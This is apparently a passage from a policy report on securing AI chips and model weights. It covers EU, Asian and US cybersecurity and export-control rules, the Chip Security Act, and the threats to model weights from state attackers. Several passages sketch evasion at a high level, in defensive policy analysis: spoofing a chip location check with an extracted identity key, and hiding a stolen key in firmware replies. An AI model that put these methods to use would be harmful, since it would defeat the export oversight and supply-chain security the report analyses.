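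National law must set the maximum fine for important entities at no less than €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide annual turnover, and for essential entities at no less than €10 million or 2%, whichever is higher in each case. ASML's annual sales exceed €30 billion, so at the 1.4% rate its maximum fine would be at least €420 million, compared with the $4.8 million that a Taiwanese court imposed on Tokyo Electron's subsidiary.

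A company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. An incident is significant if it has caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company or considerable damage to others. This definition would probably cover a theft like the one at NXP, even though the company reported no material damage. The reporting duty would not have made NXP notice the hackers any sooner, because it applies only once the company is aware of the incident.

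The directive takes effect through national legislation, which member states had to adopt by 17 October 2024. The Netherlands, home of ASML and NXP, missed that deadline. Its government sent a bill to parliament in June 2025 and planned for the law to take effect in the second quarter of 2026.

### How the Cyber Resilience Act classifies chips

The Cyber Resilience Act applies across the EU without national legislation. It covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to another device or a network, and Texas Instruments lists microprocessors among the products covered. The duties fall mainly on the company that markets a product under its own name. Nvidia is therefore responsible for its accelerators, and TSMC has no direct duties under the act for chips it makes to Nvidia's design.

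The act covers equipment makers when they sell to a factory in the EU. A machine that ASML ships from the Netherlands to Taiwan would normally fall outside it, because ASML is not placing the machine on the EU market. The machines that print most AI chips therefore do not have to meet the act's requirements, though they would in practice if ASML sold the same version everywhere.

The act sorts products by how much harm their failure could do:

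| Class | Chips and similar hardware | Who assesses them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Chips outside the listed categories | The manufacturer |
| Important, class I | Processors with security-related functions, and application-specific or reprogrammable chips with such functions | The manufacturer, if it fully applies recognised European standards; otherwise an outside body |
| Important, class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers | An outside body |
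| Critical | Smartcards, secure elements and devices with security boxes | An outside body, unless the European Commission makes a European security certificate compulsory |

The Commission described these categories in technical terms in a regulation that took effect on 21 December 2025. HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* notes that the regulation does not amend the act. A product belongs to a category if its core functionality fits the description. Including a listed component does not by itself put the product in that component's class, so an accelerator is not in class II merely because it contains a tamper-resistant root of trust.

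The act's lists do not name GPUs or AI accelerators. One could class an accelerator as an ordinary product, since it mainly does arithmetic, or as a class I product, since it also checks firmware, stores keys and encrypts data. The classification may make little practical difference. Nvidia could assess an ordinary product itself, without an outside examiner, and could do the same for a class I product once recognised standards exist and it applies them in full.

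### One accelerator sold in Europe

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 and cover products already sold, although most of the act does not yet apply. For example, if Nvidia sold an accelerator to a data centre in Finland in spring 2026, it must report any flaw in the accelerator that it knows attackers are exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the accelerator's security.

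An incident counts as severe if it could lead to malicious code running in the product or on a customer's network. Stealing a signing key would qualify even if the thief had not yet used it. Stealing circuit plans alone probably would not, unless the plans revealed a way to defeat the chip's protections.

If Nvidia discovered at nine o'clock on a Monday that a spy had copied its key, it would owe the following:

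1. By nine on Tuesday, an early warning that states whether it suspects a malicious act.
2. By nine on Thursday, a notification with an initial assessment and any steps that customers can take.
3. Within a month of that notification, a final report on the likely cause and the remedy.

For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available. In both cases Nvidia must also tell affected customers. The act sets no deadline in hours for this, but the authorities can warn customers themselves if Nvidia is slow. The data centre could therefore learn of the theft within days from Nvidia or the authorities, instead of waiting for each firm in a chain of contracts to pass on the news.

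The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. The accelerator sold in 2026 stays exempt from them unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. If Nvidia sells the data centre another unit in January 2028, that one must comply even if the model is old. For that unit, Nvidia must:

- assess the security risks from planning to maintenance, and keep the assessment up to date;
- sell it with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities;
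- protect data against unauthorised access and programs against unauthorised changes;
- check that components from other companies do not weaken it;
- list its main software components, test it regularly and fix flaws without delay;
- provide free security updates for at least five years, or for its expected working life if that is shorter;
- complete the conformity assessment, sign a declaration, attach the CE mark and keep the documents for at least ten years.

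The rule on known vulnerabilities is stricter than E187, which allows any flaw that scores below 9.0. A chip designer such as Nvidia could no longer sell a chip in the EU while knowing that an attacker could exploit a flaw on its private list of unfixed flaws. The designer would still have some discretion, because its own risk assessment determines how several of the requirements apply. It might conclude, for example, that it need not defend against elaborate physical attacks because its customers keep their servers in guarded buildings.

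The act covers the designer's own network much less fully. It calls for a secure way of distributing updates, which is hard to provide without protecting the signing key, but it does not specify how to guard the key. Theft of that key could affect every accelerator in a model line. The act also covers the manufacturer's online services that a product depends on, but not the security of the company's network as a whole. NIS2 governs that, but it may not apply to Nvidia, in which case neither law would directly require the company to protect the key.

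Another gap concerns chips that a company keeps rather than sells. Renting out TPUs, as Google does, is not a sale in the sense that normally triggers the act, but NIS2 would cover Google as a cloud company.

### Penalties and foreign firms

Authorities can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the essential requirements or the reporting duties. For a chip designer with annual sales of $200 billion, the maximum fine would be $5 billion. Authorities can also order a company to withdraw or recall a product.

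The act binds the companies that bring products into the EU as well as the manufacturers. This matters for a company like Nvidia, which makes its security decisions in California, where European inspectors cannot enter its offices. An importer may sell only products that comply and must hold proof that the manufacturer has assessed them. In Broadband Breakfast's *Law and Security Merge as Supply Chain Regulations Multiply* (2026), Cisco lawyer Chris Hale jokingly calls the act the "Market Access Act".

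This gives regulators power over the accelerator but not over the office where engineers designed it. The fine is a more believable threat than a sales ban, which would also hurt Europe's own AI companies because they have few alternatives to Nvidia. A regulator would probably ban sales only if a company refused to fix a serious flaw.

Outside assessors could be scarce, as they were in the Pentagon's CMMC programme. The European Union asked member states to try to have enough assessors by 11 December 2026, a year before most products need to comply. Accelerators will probably not need an outside assessment, so a shortage would mainly affect makers of tamper-resistant chips and secure elements.

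### A shared database of flaws

The reporting duties require companies to describe dangerous flaws that they may not have fixed yet. The reports go through a single platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The national response team that first receives a report normally passes it to its counterparts in every member state where the product is sold. A state attacker who broke into the platform, or recruited someone with access, could learn about flaws in many companies' products at once.

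The law limits this risk in several ways. Companies must report only flaws that somebody is already exploiting, so Nvidia would not hand over its private list. The 72-hour notification needs only general information about the flaw and the attack. A response team can delay sharing a report on security grounds, and in exceptional cases it can temporarily withhold the details even from ENISA. ENISA must secure the platform and disclose any incident that affects it. By September 2028, the Commission must review how well the system works.

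These safeguards weaken the objection but do not fully answer it. One government may already be exploiting a flaw that others have not discovered, and even a general description helps a skilled team find it. But if the flaw is in an accelerator's memory isolation, withholding the information would be worse for most AI developers, because they would not know to move their weights to safer machines.

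### Standards for weaker attackers

European standards bodies are writing technical standards for each class of product, and a company that applies them is legally presumed to comply. CENELEC's draft *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) covers devices that face attackers with "low but non-negligible attack potential". Its draft for smartcards and secure elements, *prEN 50764:2026* (2026), covers moderate and high attack potential.

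A state attacker would rank at or above the top of that scale. The draft for secure elements shows that regulators can ask for more when a chip is small and has a single purpose. An equally demanding standard for an accelerator with tens of billions of transistors would be much harder to write, and nobody has proposed one under the act.

EU legislators intended the act as a minimum. Member states may not add cybersecurity conditions to the sale of covered products, but any buyer may demand more for its own use, and governments may set extra requirements for products bought for national security. An AI laboratory could therefore write the SL5 draft's hardware features into a purchase contract without conflicting with the act. A minimum is reasonable for a law that also covers consumer products such as baby monitors, but it means a CE mark on an accelerator will be poor evidence that the chip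 can resist a foreign intelligence service.

### The proposed law on high-risk suppliers

On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Proposes Cybersecurity Act 2* describes the proposal as the EU's first general framework for the security of technology supply chains. According to eucrim's *Commission Proposes Reform of the Cybersecurity Act*, the Commission could designate certain suppliers as high-risk after a joint risk assessment, particularly those with links to countries that raise security concerns.

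Companies covered by NIS2 could then no longer install components from those suppliers in their most important systems and would have to phase out any already installed. Mondaq's *European Commission announces new cybersecurity package* adds that the rules might also require outside audits, staff vetting and a diverse set of suppliers, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. Mobile networks would have to remove high-risk suppliers, according to Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026).

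Like the American ban on chips from SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, this part of the proposal is limited because it mostly concerns where a component comes from. The audits and staff vetting could do more against intruders at trusted suppliers if regulators extended them to those suppliers' premises.

The proposal is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (DLA Piper, February 2026) predicted adoption in late 2026 or, more likely, in 2027. Member states would then have 12 months to write the accompanying changes to NIS2 into national law.

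### Statutes and guidance in five countries

Outside the EU, governments with large chip industries have mostly used statutes to punish the theft of chip secrets or to protect power stations and banks. They have left the security of chip factories largely to guidance:

| Country | Binding on chip companies | Guidance or voluntary schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Cybersecurity law for designated infrastructure operators; security staffing rules for large listed companies | E187 certification |
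| Japan | No general cybersecurity statute for chip factories | Factory security guidelines of 2025 |
| South Korea | Protection duties for holders of national core technologies | Standards for other systems and suppliers |
| Netherlands | NIS2, through national law, and the Cyber Resilience Act | SEMI standards |
| United States | Disclosure of material incidents by listed companies | NIST's profile for chip plants |

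Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act covers government bodies and government-designated infrastructure operators. Science parks, where TSMC has many of its factories, count as an infrastructure sector, but it is unclear from the act whether TSMC is bound. The National Security Act, under which a court convicted Tokyo Electron's subsidiary, punishes theft but does not require defences against it. The government has focused on certification instead. At a conference in May, the presidential official Mark Ho called the equipment scheme the first international cybersecurity certification led by Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan eyes role as cybersecurity standard-setter at 2026 CYBERSEC* (2026).

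Japan's economic security law and its 2025 law on cyber defence impose duties on operators in sectors such as electricity, telecoms and finance. Chipmaking is not one of these sectors, so the government relies on its factory guidelines and subsidy conditions.

South Korea's industrial technology law comes closest to a statutory duty written for chip secrets. It requires companies that hold national core technologies, which include advanced memory processes, to restrict access to them, manage the staff who handle them and report suspected leaks. Samsung and SK Hynix are both bound by it. The law would help against an insider like Chen Li-ming, but it protects know-how and barely addresses tampering with finished chips.

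In the United States, NIST's profile for chip plants is voluntary, and purchasing rules apply only to companies that sell to the government. The broadest incident-reporting law, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, would require covered companies to report a serious incident within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. Those duties begin only when a final rule from the cybersecurity agency CISA takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, then moved its target for the final rule from October 2025 to May 2026. As proposed, the rule would cover most large companies in 16 infrastructure sectors, probably including the main American chip firms.

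Listed American companies, including Nvidia, Intel and Applied Materials, already have to tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. But the rule protects shareholders, and the theft of a chip designer's list of unfixed flaws might alarm an AI developer without changing the designer's share price. A designer that judged the theft immaterial would not have to disclose it under this rule.

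### One incident and several deadlines

A large chip company could owe reports on the same break-in to several governments:

| Rule | First report due | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|
| India's incident-reporting directions | 6 hours | Notices the incident |
| NIS2 | 24 hours | Becomes aware of a significant incident |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Becomes aware of a severe incident or exploited flaw |
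| US infrastructure reporting law, once in effect | 72 hours | Reasonably believes that a covered incident has occurred |
| US rule for listed companies | Four business days | Decides that the incident is material |

Companies complain that reporting rules take up their investigators' time in the first hours of an attack, when they know least. The early warnings required in Europe are short, which reduces the burden. According to DLA Piper, the European Commission has also proposed a single entry point at ENISA for reports under different EU laws, though this would not help with reports to US or Indian authorities. NIS2 sets only minimum requirements, so a company with sites in several member states can still face different national rules.

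The EU's Cyber Resilience Act can also benefit customers outside Europe. Cassie Crossley, who manages suppliers at Schneider Electric, said at a conference covered by Broadband Breakfast that multinationals subject to the Act will pass its requirements on to suppliers worldwide. Giving all customers the same firmware is also usually cheaper than maintaining a secure version for Europe and a weaker one for everyone else, so an AI developer in Texas could get more secure firmware even though the Act gives it no rights.

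### Binding suppliers or AI developers

The EU's AI Act puts the cybersecurity duty on the AI developer. A company that provides a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one of the most capable models, must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

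Signatories must set a security goal that covers insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers they expect. Each developer judges for itself whether to expect attacks by states. Signatories must also report serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, within five days.

The code does not bind Nvidia or TSMC as suppliers. It could affect them if a developer decided it needed, for example, better confidential computing to reach its security goal and asked Nvidia for it. Nvidia could decline, and the developer might then comply by adding guards and limiting outgoing data instead. Singapore passes duties on to suppliers more firmly. The lawyer Kate Growley told the same conference that hospitals and banks there must contractually require their cloud providers to meet the same standards as they do. A similar rule for AI developers would give them more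 leverage over suppliers, but it could leave them without chips if a dominant supplier refused.

There are good reasons to start with the developer. It knows which weights are valuable, it suffers directly if someone steals them, and a limit on outgoing data works no matter which supplier has failed. Regulators would also need to supervise only a handful of companies and would not impose new costs on every maker of valves and sensors.

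But no developer can guard a signing key in Nvidia's offices, and a small developer lacks the bargaining power to check how Nvidia does it. A duty on the designer would protect all its customers, including the small ones. A sensible division would require developers to protect their weights and designers to do a few narrow things that only they can do, above all protecting signing keys and warning customers quickly when something goes wrong. The Cyber Resilience Act already requires the warning, but it does not specify how designers must guard the keys.

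## Duties attached to export controls

The US government could use export controls to make chip companies improve their cybersecurity, but it has barely tried. It has mostly used them to decide who may receive chips. The controls can put pressure on Nvidia because it exports American designs, and on TSMC because it relies on American machines. This could fill gaps left by other countries' laws, since European inspectors cannot enter Nvidia's offices in California and Taiwanese law may not require TSMC to defend its factories against hackers.

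### How American rules reach foreign factories

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, claims authority over some goods made entirely abroad. Under its "foreign direct product" rules, a chip may need an American licence if its maker used certain American technology, software or machines. TSMC uses machines from Applied Materials, for example, so BIS can control some chips that never pass through the United States.

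BIS has extended this authority several times. Its October 2023 rules restricted foundries "wherever located" from sending chips to certain blacklisted companies, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In December 2024 it added two more foreign direct product rules, as Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* explains, and gained authority over more chipmaking equipment from other countries. It exempted equipment from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own export controls. The United States therefore claims more authority over ASML and Tokyo Electron than it has used so far.

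Congress may go further with the proposed MATCH Act, which would have American officials negotiate with allies first and then impose controls on foreign equipment makers. Those companies would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

### From licence condition to lost licence

Suppose a foundry needs an American licence to ship accelerators to a data centre in Malaysia. Commerce could turn the licence into an enterprise security duty in three steps:

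1. It grants the licence on condition that the foundry keeps customers' layouts off its office network and reports intrusions within 72 hours.
2. An approved auditor inspects the foundry every year and sends Commerce the results.
3. If the foundry fails and does not fix the problem by a deadline, Commerce suspends the licence and refuses new ones.

Commerce would not need a new Taiwanese law for this, although its auditors would need permission to enter a factory in Taiwan.

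In January 2026 the US Department of Commerce set conditions for selling certain accelerators to China. According to the Federal Register text, the receiving company must screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorised remote access, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American customers. The screening condition is a precedent for using a licence to govern what a foreign company does after delivery.

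The disk-drive maker Seagate went through the other two steps. In 2023 it agreed to pay $300 million for sending more than seven million drives to Huawei without a licence. BIS brought the case under a foreign direct product rule. The settlement required several years of audits and included a five-year export ban that would take effect only if Seagate broke the terms. But the audits covered compliance with export rules, and Commerce has no comparable record of judging a company's defences against spies.

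### Security conditions that Commerce abandoned

In 2024, Commerce created an authorisation that let approved operators of data centres abroad receive accelerators without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, operators had to describe their physical and network security, accept on-site reviews and report to Commerce.

The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required "certain safety and security mitigations" for access to large numbers of accelerators (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). Approved operators had to meet standards that included FedRAMP High, the strictest security baseline the US government sets for cloud services handling unclassified data. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced models.

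These duties required defending against intrusion, and they came closer than any other export rule to protecting model weights. But they applied to data-centre operators, so they could have affected Nvidia or TSMC only through purchase contracts.

Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. In November 2026 it formally removed the rule, the control on model weights and the data-centre authorisation, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule shows that the government can write cybersecurity standards into export law, but not whether they work, because Commerce never enforced it.

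### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The replacement rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and targets Chinese companies that rent computing power they are not allowed to buy. Exporters need a licence if they know that accelerators will go to a data centre that gives such companies more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is the computing power of about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 accelerators, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also applies to companies from Macau and the other countries on the same American list, including Russia and Iran.

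An exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them, and keep records of the data centre's own checks. If the operator will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The duty continues after delivery, and an operator that later starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese company needs permission.

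The rule also tightens controls on foundries and packaging firms. These date from January 2025, a few months after analysts found a chip made by TSMC inside a Huawei accelerator. When a foundry exports certain advanced chips, Commerce presumes that they are data-centre accelerators and need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome that presumption:

- The chip's designer is on Commerce's list of approved designers.
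- An approved packaging firm handles the chip.
- The designer is "authorised", a temporary status for companies from Taiwan and certain other countries.

Authorised designers must provide information about themselves and their chips. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*, the 2025 rules also required designers seeking authorised status after 13 April 2026 to apply for full approval, and their temporary status would end 180 days after they applied. Foundries had to complete a vetting form for these customers.

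The November rule requires a licence for certain advanced chips, whatever their destination, if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers cannot become authorised, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

These duties require a company to find out who its customers are, but none requires it to defend itself against intrusion, such as a spy stealing a signing key.

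Commerce could attach a security duty to the list of approved designers by requiring each designer to prove, before joining, that several people must approve each of its firmware signatures. Foundries would then have trouble shipping chips for a designer that refused. This requirement would reach designers more directly than a licence condition on the data centre, but Commerce has not proposed it.

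### What the Chip Security Act would require

The main dispute in this area is over the Chip Security Act. Its sponsor, Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, wants to stop smugglers from diverting exported accelerators to China. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. Supporters, including FDD Action in *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), argue that the bill would make existing export controls more effective.

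The bill has become weaker since its introduction. The table compares the original, as reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), with the version in Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*:

| Subject | May 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| What an exported accelerator needs | Location verification | A mechanism that can reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted it |
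| Reports of diversion or tampering | Commerce must require them | Commerce may require reports when a check fails or someone tampers with a chip |
| Changing how smuggled chips work | Commerce must study it | No such study |
| Kill switches | No mention | The act does not direct Commerce to require them |
| Foundries | No exemption | Exempt from the mechanism requirements unless they also design the chip |
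| Improved mechanisms | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |

Under the June version, Commerce would have 210 days to tell Congress which mechanisms it planned to use, and another 60 to propose regulations. It could accept regular inspections, an inventory certified by a reliable company, electronic location checks or another method that worked well enough. It could also vary the requirements by region and company. The duty would cover only exported products, not accelerators already in the United States.

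The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. By October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate's version had only cleared committee, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026).

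In early December, leaders of both chambers and the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the final defence bill, which neither chamber had yet passed. Eastland's sources said the act had changed little. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that lawmakers had circulated revised wording in November, so the final requirements could differ from the June version.

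### How a location check works

A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the accelerator a random number. The accelerator signs it with a secret identity key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets an upper limit on the distance:

distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) ÷ 2

Each millisecond of round-trip time adds at most 150 kilometres to the possible distance between the server and the accelerator. If a server in Singapore receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds, the accelerator is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Mainland China is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the accelerator cannot be there. Signals on an ordinary internet connection travel more slowly than light in a vacuum, so the true distance is probably much less.

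A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but cannot speed it up, so he can only make the chip look farther away than it is. To fake a location near Singapore, he would have to extract the chip's identity key and use it in another device there. The TEE.fail attack extracted a comparable key from an Intel processor. A location check that relies on the server's main processor could therefore be much easier to cheat than one that relies on a well-protected key inside the accelerator.

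Distance limits are less useful near a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a local server within about a millisecond to rule out a Chinese location. Delays in network equipment could easily use up that time.

Smugglers can also disconnect a chip, which would make the location check fail without showing where the chip was. A broken chip would fail the check in the same way. If 2% of 100,000 exported accelerators were offline for repairs, the Commerce Department would have 2,000 failed checks to explain. Inspectors would still have to visit some data centres.

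In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that a dishonest operator could prepare for the "periodic" inspections the bill calls for. Rehman, who has no legal training, wants some inspections to happen at random or at very short notice, as in nuclear verification. The June version would allow Commerce to require this but would not oblige it to do so.

### Kill switches and back doors

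As its supporters say, the Chip Security Act requires neither a kill switch, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, nor a back door, a hidden way into it. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) had already added limits on kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area) and compulsory hardware changes. It also dropped the study of ways to change how smuggled chips work.

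Under the June version, nothing in the act directs Commerce to require kill switches, but the act does not ban them and leaves Commerce's other export powers intact. The 2026 amendment also weakens the protection for cybersecurity. It rules out directing Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, where the 2025 draft had only "undermine".

Nvidia, the technology trade group TechNet and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law object that compulsory mechanisms would add weaknesses or burdens. In August 2025, Nvidia compared kill switches to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip of the 1990s that gave the government a way to read messages. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could bypass this access. The Clipper Chip is a good argument against giving anyone secret control over chips, but it has little in common with a location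 check that only measures a delay.

The added risk depends on which mechanism Commerce chooses. Having a technician count servers adds no software to the accelerator. An electronic check adds code that could contain mistakes, and it needs a connection from the data centre to an outside server. An attacker who had compromised the firmware might hide a stolen 32-byte encryption key in a reply to that server. The check also conflicts with the SL5 draft's isolated weight enclaves, which would have to open another connection to the outside. Commerce could avoid the conflict by accepting inspections instead at sites with these enclaves.

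If Commerce kept a record of where each exported accelerator is and who uses it, the record would create another risk. Rehman wants it to be compulsory because it could help to verify a future treaty, but a state attacker could also use it to find a company's data centres and decide which suppliers or staff to approach. Many large data centres are already publicly known, so the record would probably be most useful for finding small or secret ones.

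The claim that tracking chips is impractical has become much weaker. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, later said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia had put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment.

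Nvidia announced on 30 November that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track accelerators for American audits. This suggests that tracking is feasible for Nvidia, but smaller designers may find it harder. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the cost, and the bill would require the Commerce Department to analyse costs before choosing a mechanism.

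Even a perfect location check would show only that a chip is in the right country. It would not reveal a spy in the data centre or protect the designer's signing key. One provision of the bill comes close to a wider security duty by requiring a company that certifies its own inventory to keep "continuous and sufficiently secure control" of the accelerators, including during repair and disposal. Commerce could read this as requiring network defences as well as physical security, but the bill does not define "sufficiently secure".

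The later assessments could also lead to a product security duty. Commerce would have to examine ways to prevent tampering and could examine ways to prevent unauthorised access. If it then required better protection for identity keys, that would also strengthen attestation and make model weights harder to steal. But many such improvements need new circuits, and the June version does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks.

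### China's summons of Nvidia

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, citing American calls for tracking features. The Chip Security Act was then only a proposal, and the House draft from two weeks earlier already contained the limits on kill switches. Those limits evidently did not reassure Beijing, if its concern was genuine.

Nvidia could not easily disprove the accusation, which took China little effort to make. Buyers cannot inspect all the firmware and circuits in an accelerator, so when they are promised that it has no back door, they must rely mainly on trust in the manufacturer and its government. Compulsory tracking gives suspicious buyers another reason to doubt that promise, even if the tracking mechanism is harmless. Nvidia could reduce some of that doubt by publishing the location-check code and letting independent reviewers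 confirm that accelerators run it.

The effect on sales is harder to judge. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland. Chinese customers evidently valued the chips enough to keep buying them, despite their regulator's statements about the H20. A buyer in a friendly country has less reason than a Chinese company to fear American tracking, but also less reason to accept a feature that reports its equipment to Washington.

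### Retaliation and bargaining

China can answer export controls with its own. In September 2025, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. After the two governments reached a trade truce, BIS suspended the rule for a year (BIS, 2025). A government could likewise give up a cybersecurity condition in trade negotiations, and an AI developer that relied on it would have no say.

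Enforcement also depends on politics. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed for suspected smuggling. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that the case went to the Justice Department after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. The department blacklisted Megaspeed only on 23 November 2026, after spying allegations had become public.

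Commerce might also lack the legal power to set some of these duties. BIS had advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and it had supported a separate bill to give it authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore describes the November rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority. A rule on how a foreign foundry runs its network could raise similar objections, unless the foundry had accepted it as a condition of a licence.

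### Customers who buy elsewhere

Strict conditions could lead some customers to choose Huawei's accelerators. BIS tried to discourage this in May 2025 by saying that Huawei's Ascend chips had probably been designed or made in violation of American export controls, and by warning that anyone who used them without its permission, even outside the United States, risked penalties. But a buyer that already distrusts Washington may ignore the warning. Under the June version of the Chip Security Act, Commerce would compare American and foreign chips every year and could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security. It would have to show Congress figures and explain why its other powers had not solved the problem.

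The risk is smaller for the most capable accelerators, because few alternatives match them, but it grows as competitors improve. Foreign equipment makers can also try to remove American parts from their machines. ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so it has a reason to resist new American conditions. A security rule that caused companies to leave the American supply chain would protect less of it.

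### Using trade rules to govern security

Export controls are strongest where goods cross borders into places the United States distrusts. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the AI developers most likely to attract state attackers, and they run many of their models in American data centres. The Chip Security Act would not apply to accelerators in those data centres. A security condition on a sale to Malaysia would help an American developer only if it made the supplier improve systems that serve all its customers, such as those that sign firmware.

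An export ban is also poorly suited to punishing a security failure. If Commerce stopped TSMC from exporting accelerators because of weak access controls, Nvidia and its customers would immediately lose their supply. TSMC would know that Washington wanted to avoid this, so the threat of a ban would be less convincing than the threat of a fine. Commerce could instead refuse to approve new products or require more frequent audits until the company fixed the problem.

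Officials would need new expertise too. Checking who owns a data centre takes different skills from judging whether a spy could copy a signing key. Commerce could rely on outside specialists, but it would need a precise standard for them to apply. Narrower duties would make this easier. For example, a requirement that several people approve each firmware signature is much easier to audit than a general promise to resist foreign intelligence services.

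## How much these duties protect model weights from state attackers

A state attacker can steal model weights without attacking a chip company, by recruiting one of the AI developer's employees, breaking into the developer's network or getting someone into its building. Cybersecurity duties on Nvidia or TSMC don't prevent any of these attacks, so their value depends partly on how well the developer defends against them.

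### Routes that need no supplier

Employees already have access that outsiders would have to break in to get. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google employee charged with stealing thousands of pages of confidential AI information for China, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. In October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture.

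Outsiders have also entered AI developers' networks. In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and reached the company's main code repository. OpenAI says the repository does not contain its model weights. In October another security firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had hacked Anthropic and reached internal chat channels where staff discussed sensitive model details. Anthropic said the data included some business contacts and basic account records.

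Fireworks AI, a start-up that runs models for other companies, came closer to losing models themselves. Intruders used its internal credentials in early October to enter customers' accounts, and in some cases obtained datasets and partly built models, according to UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*.

Physical entry ranges from the theft of a drive to the military seizure of a data centre. The SL5 draft addresses it with guarded zones that only the most thoroughly vetted staff may enter unescorted and where nobody may work alone.

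Attackers can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a company trains its own model on another model's answers, which it can collect through ordinary customer accounts. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The resulting models usually perform much worse than the originals, so the weights are still worth stealing.

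### Theft of know-how

A rival may want the methods behind a model more than the model itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights and count 44 ways to steal them. Seven involve recruiting, pressuring or deceiving people, and only four go through suppliers. The 20 experts they consulted considered human intelligence, or information gathered from people, the biggest threat. This includes what employees reveal when they say too much at a conference or a party.

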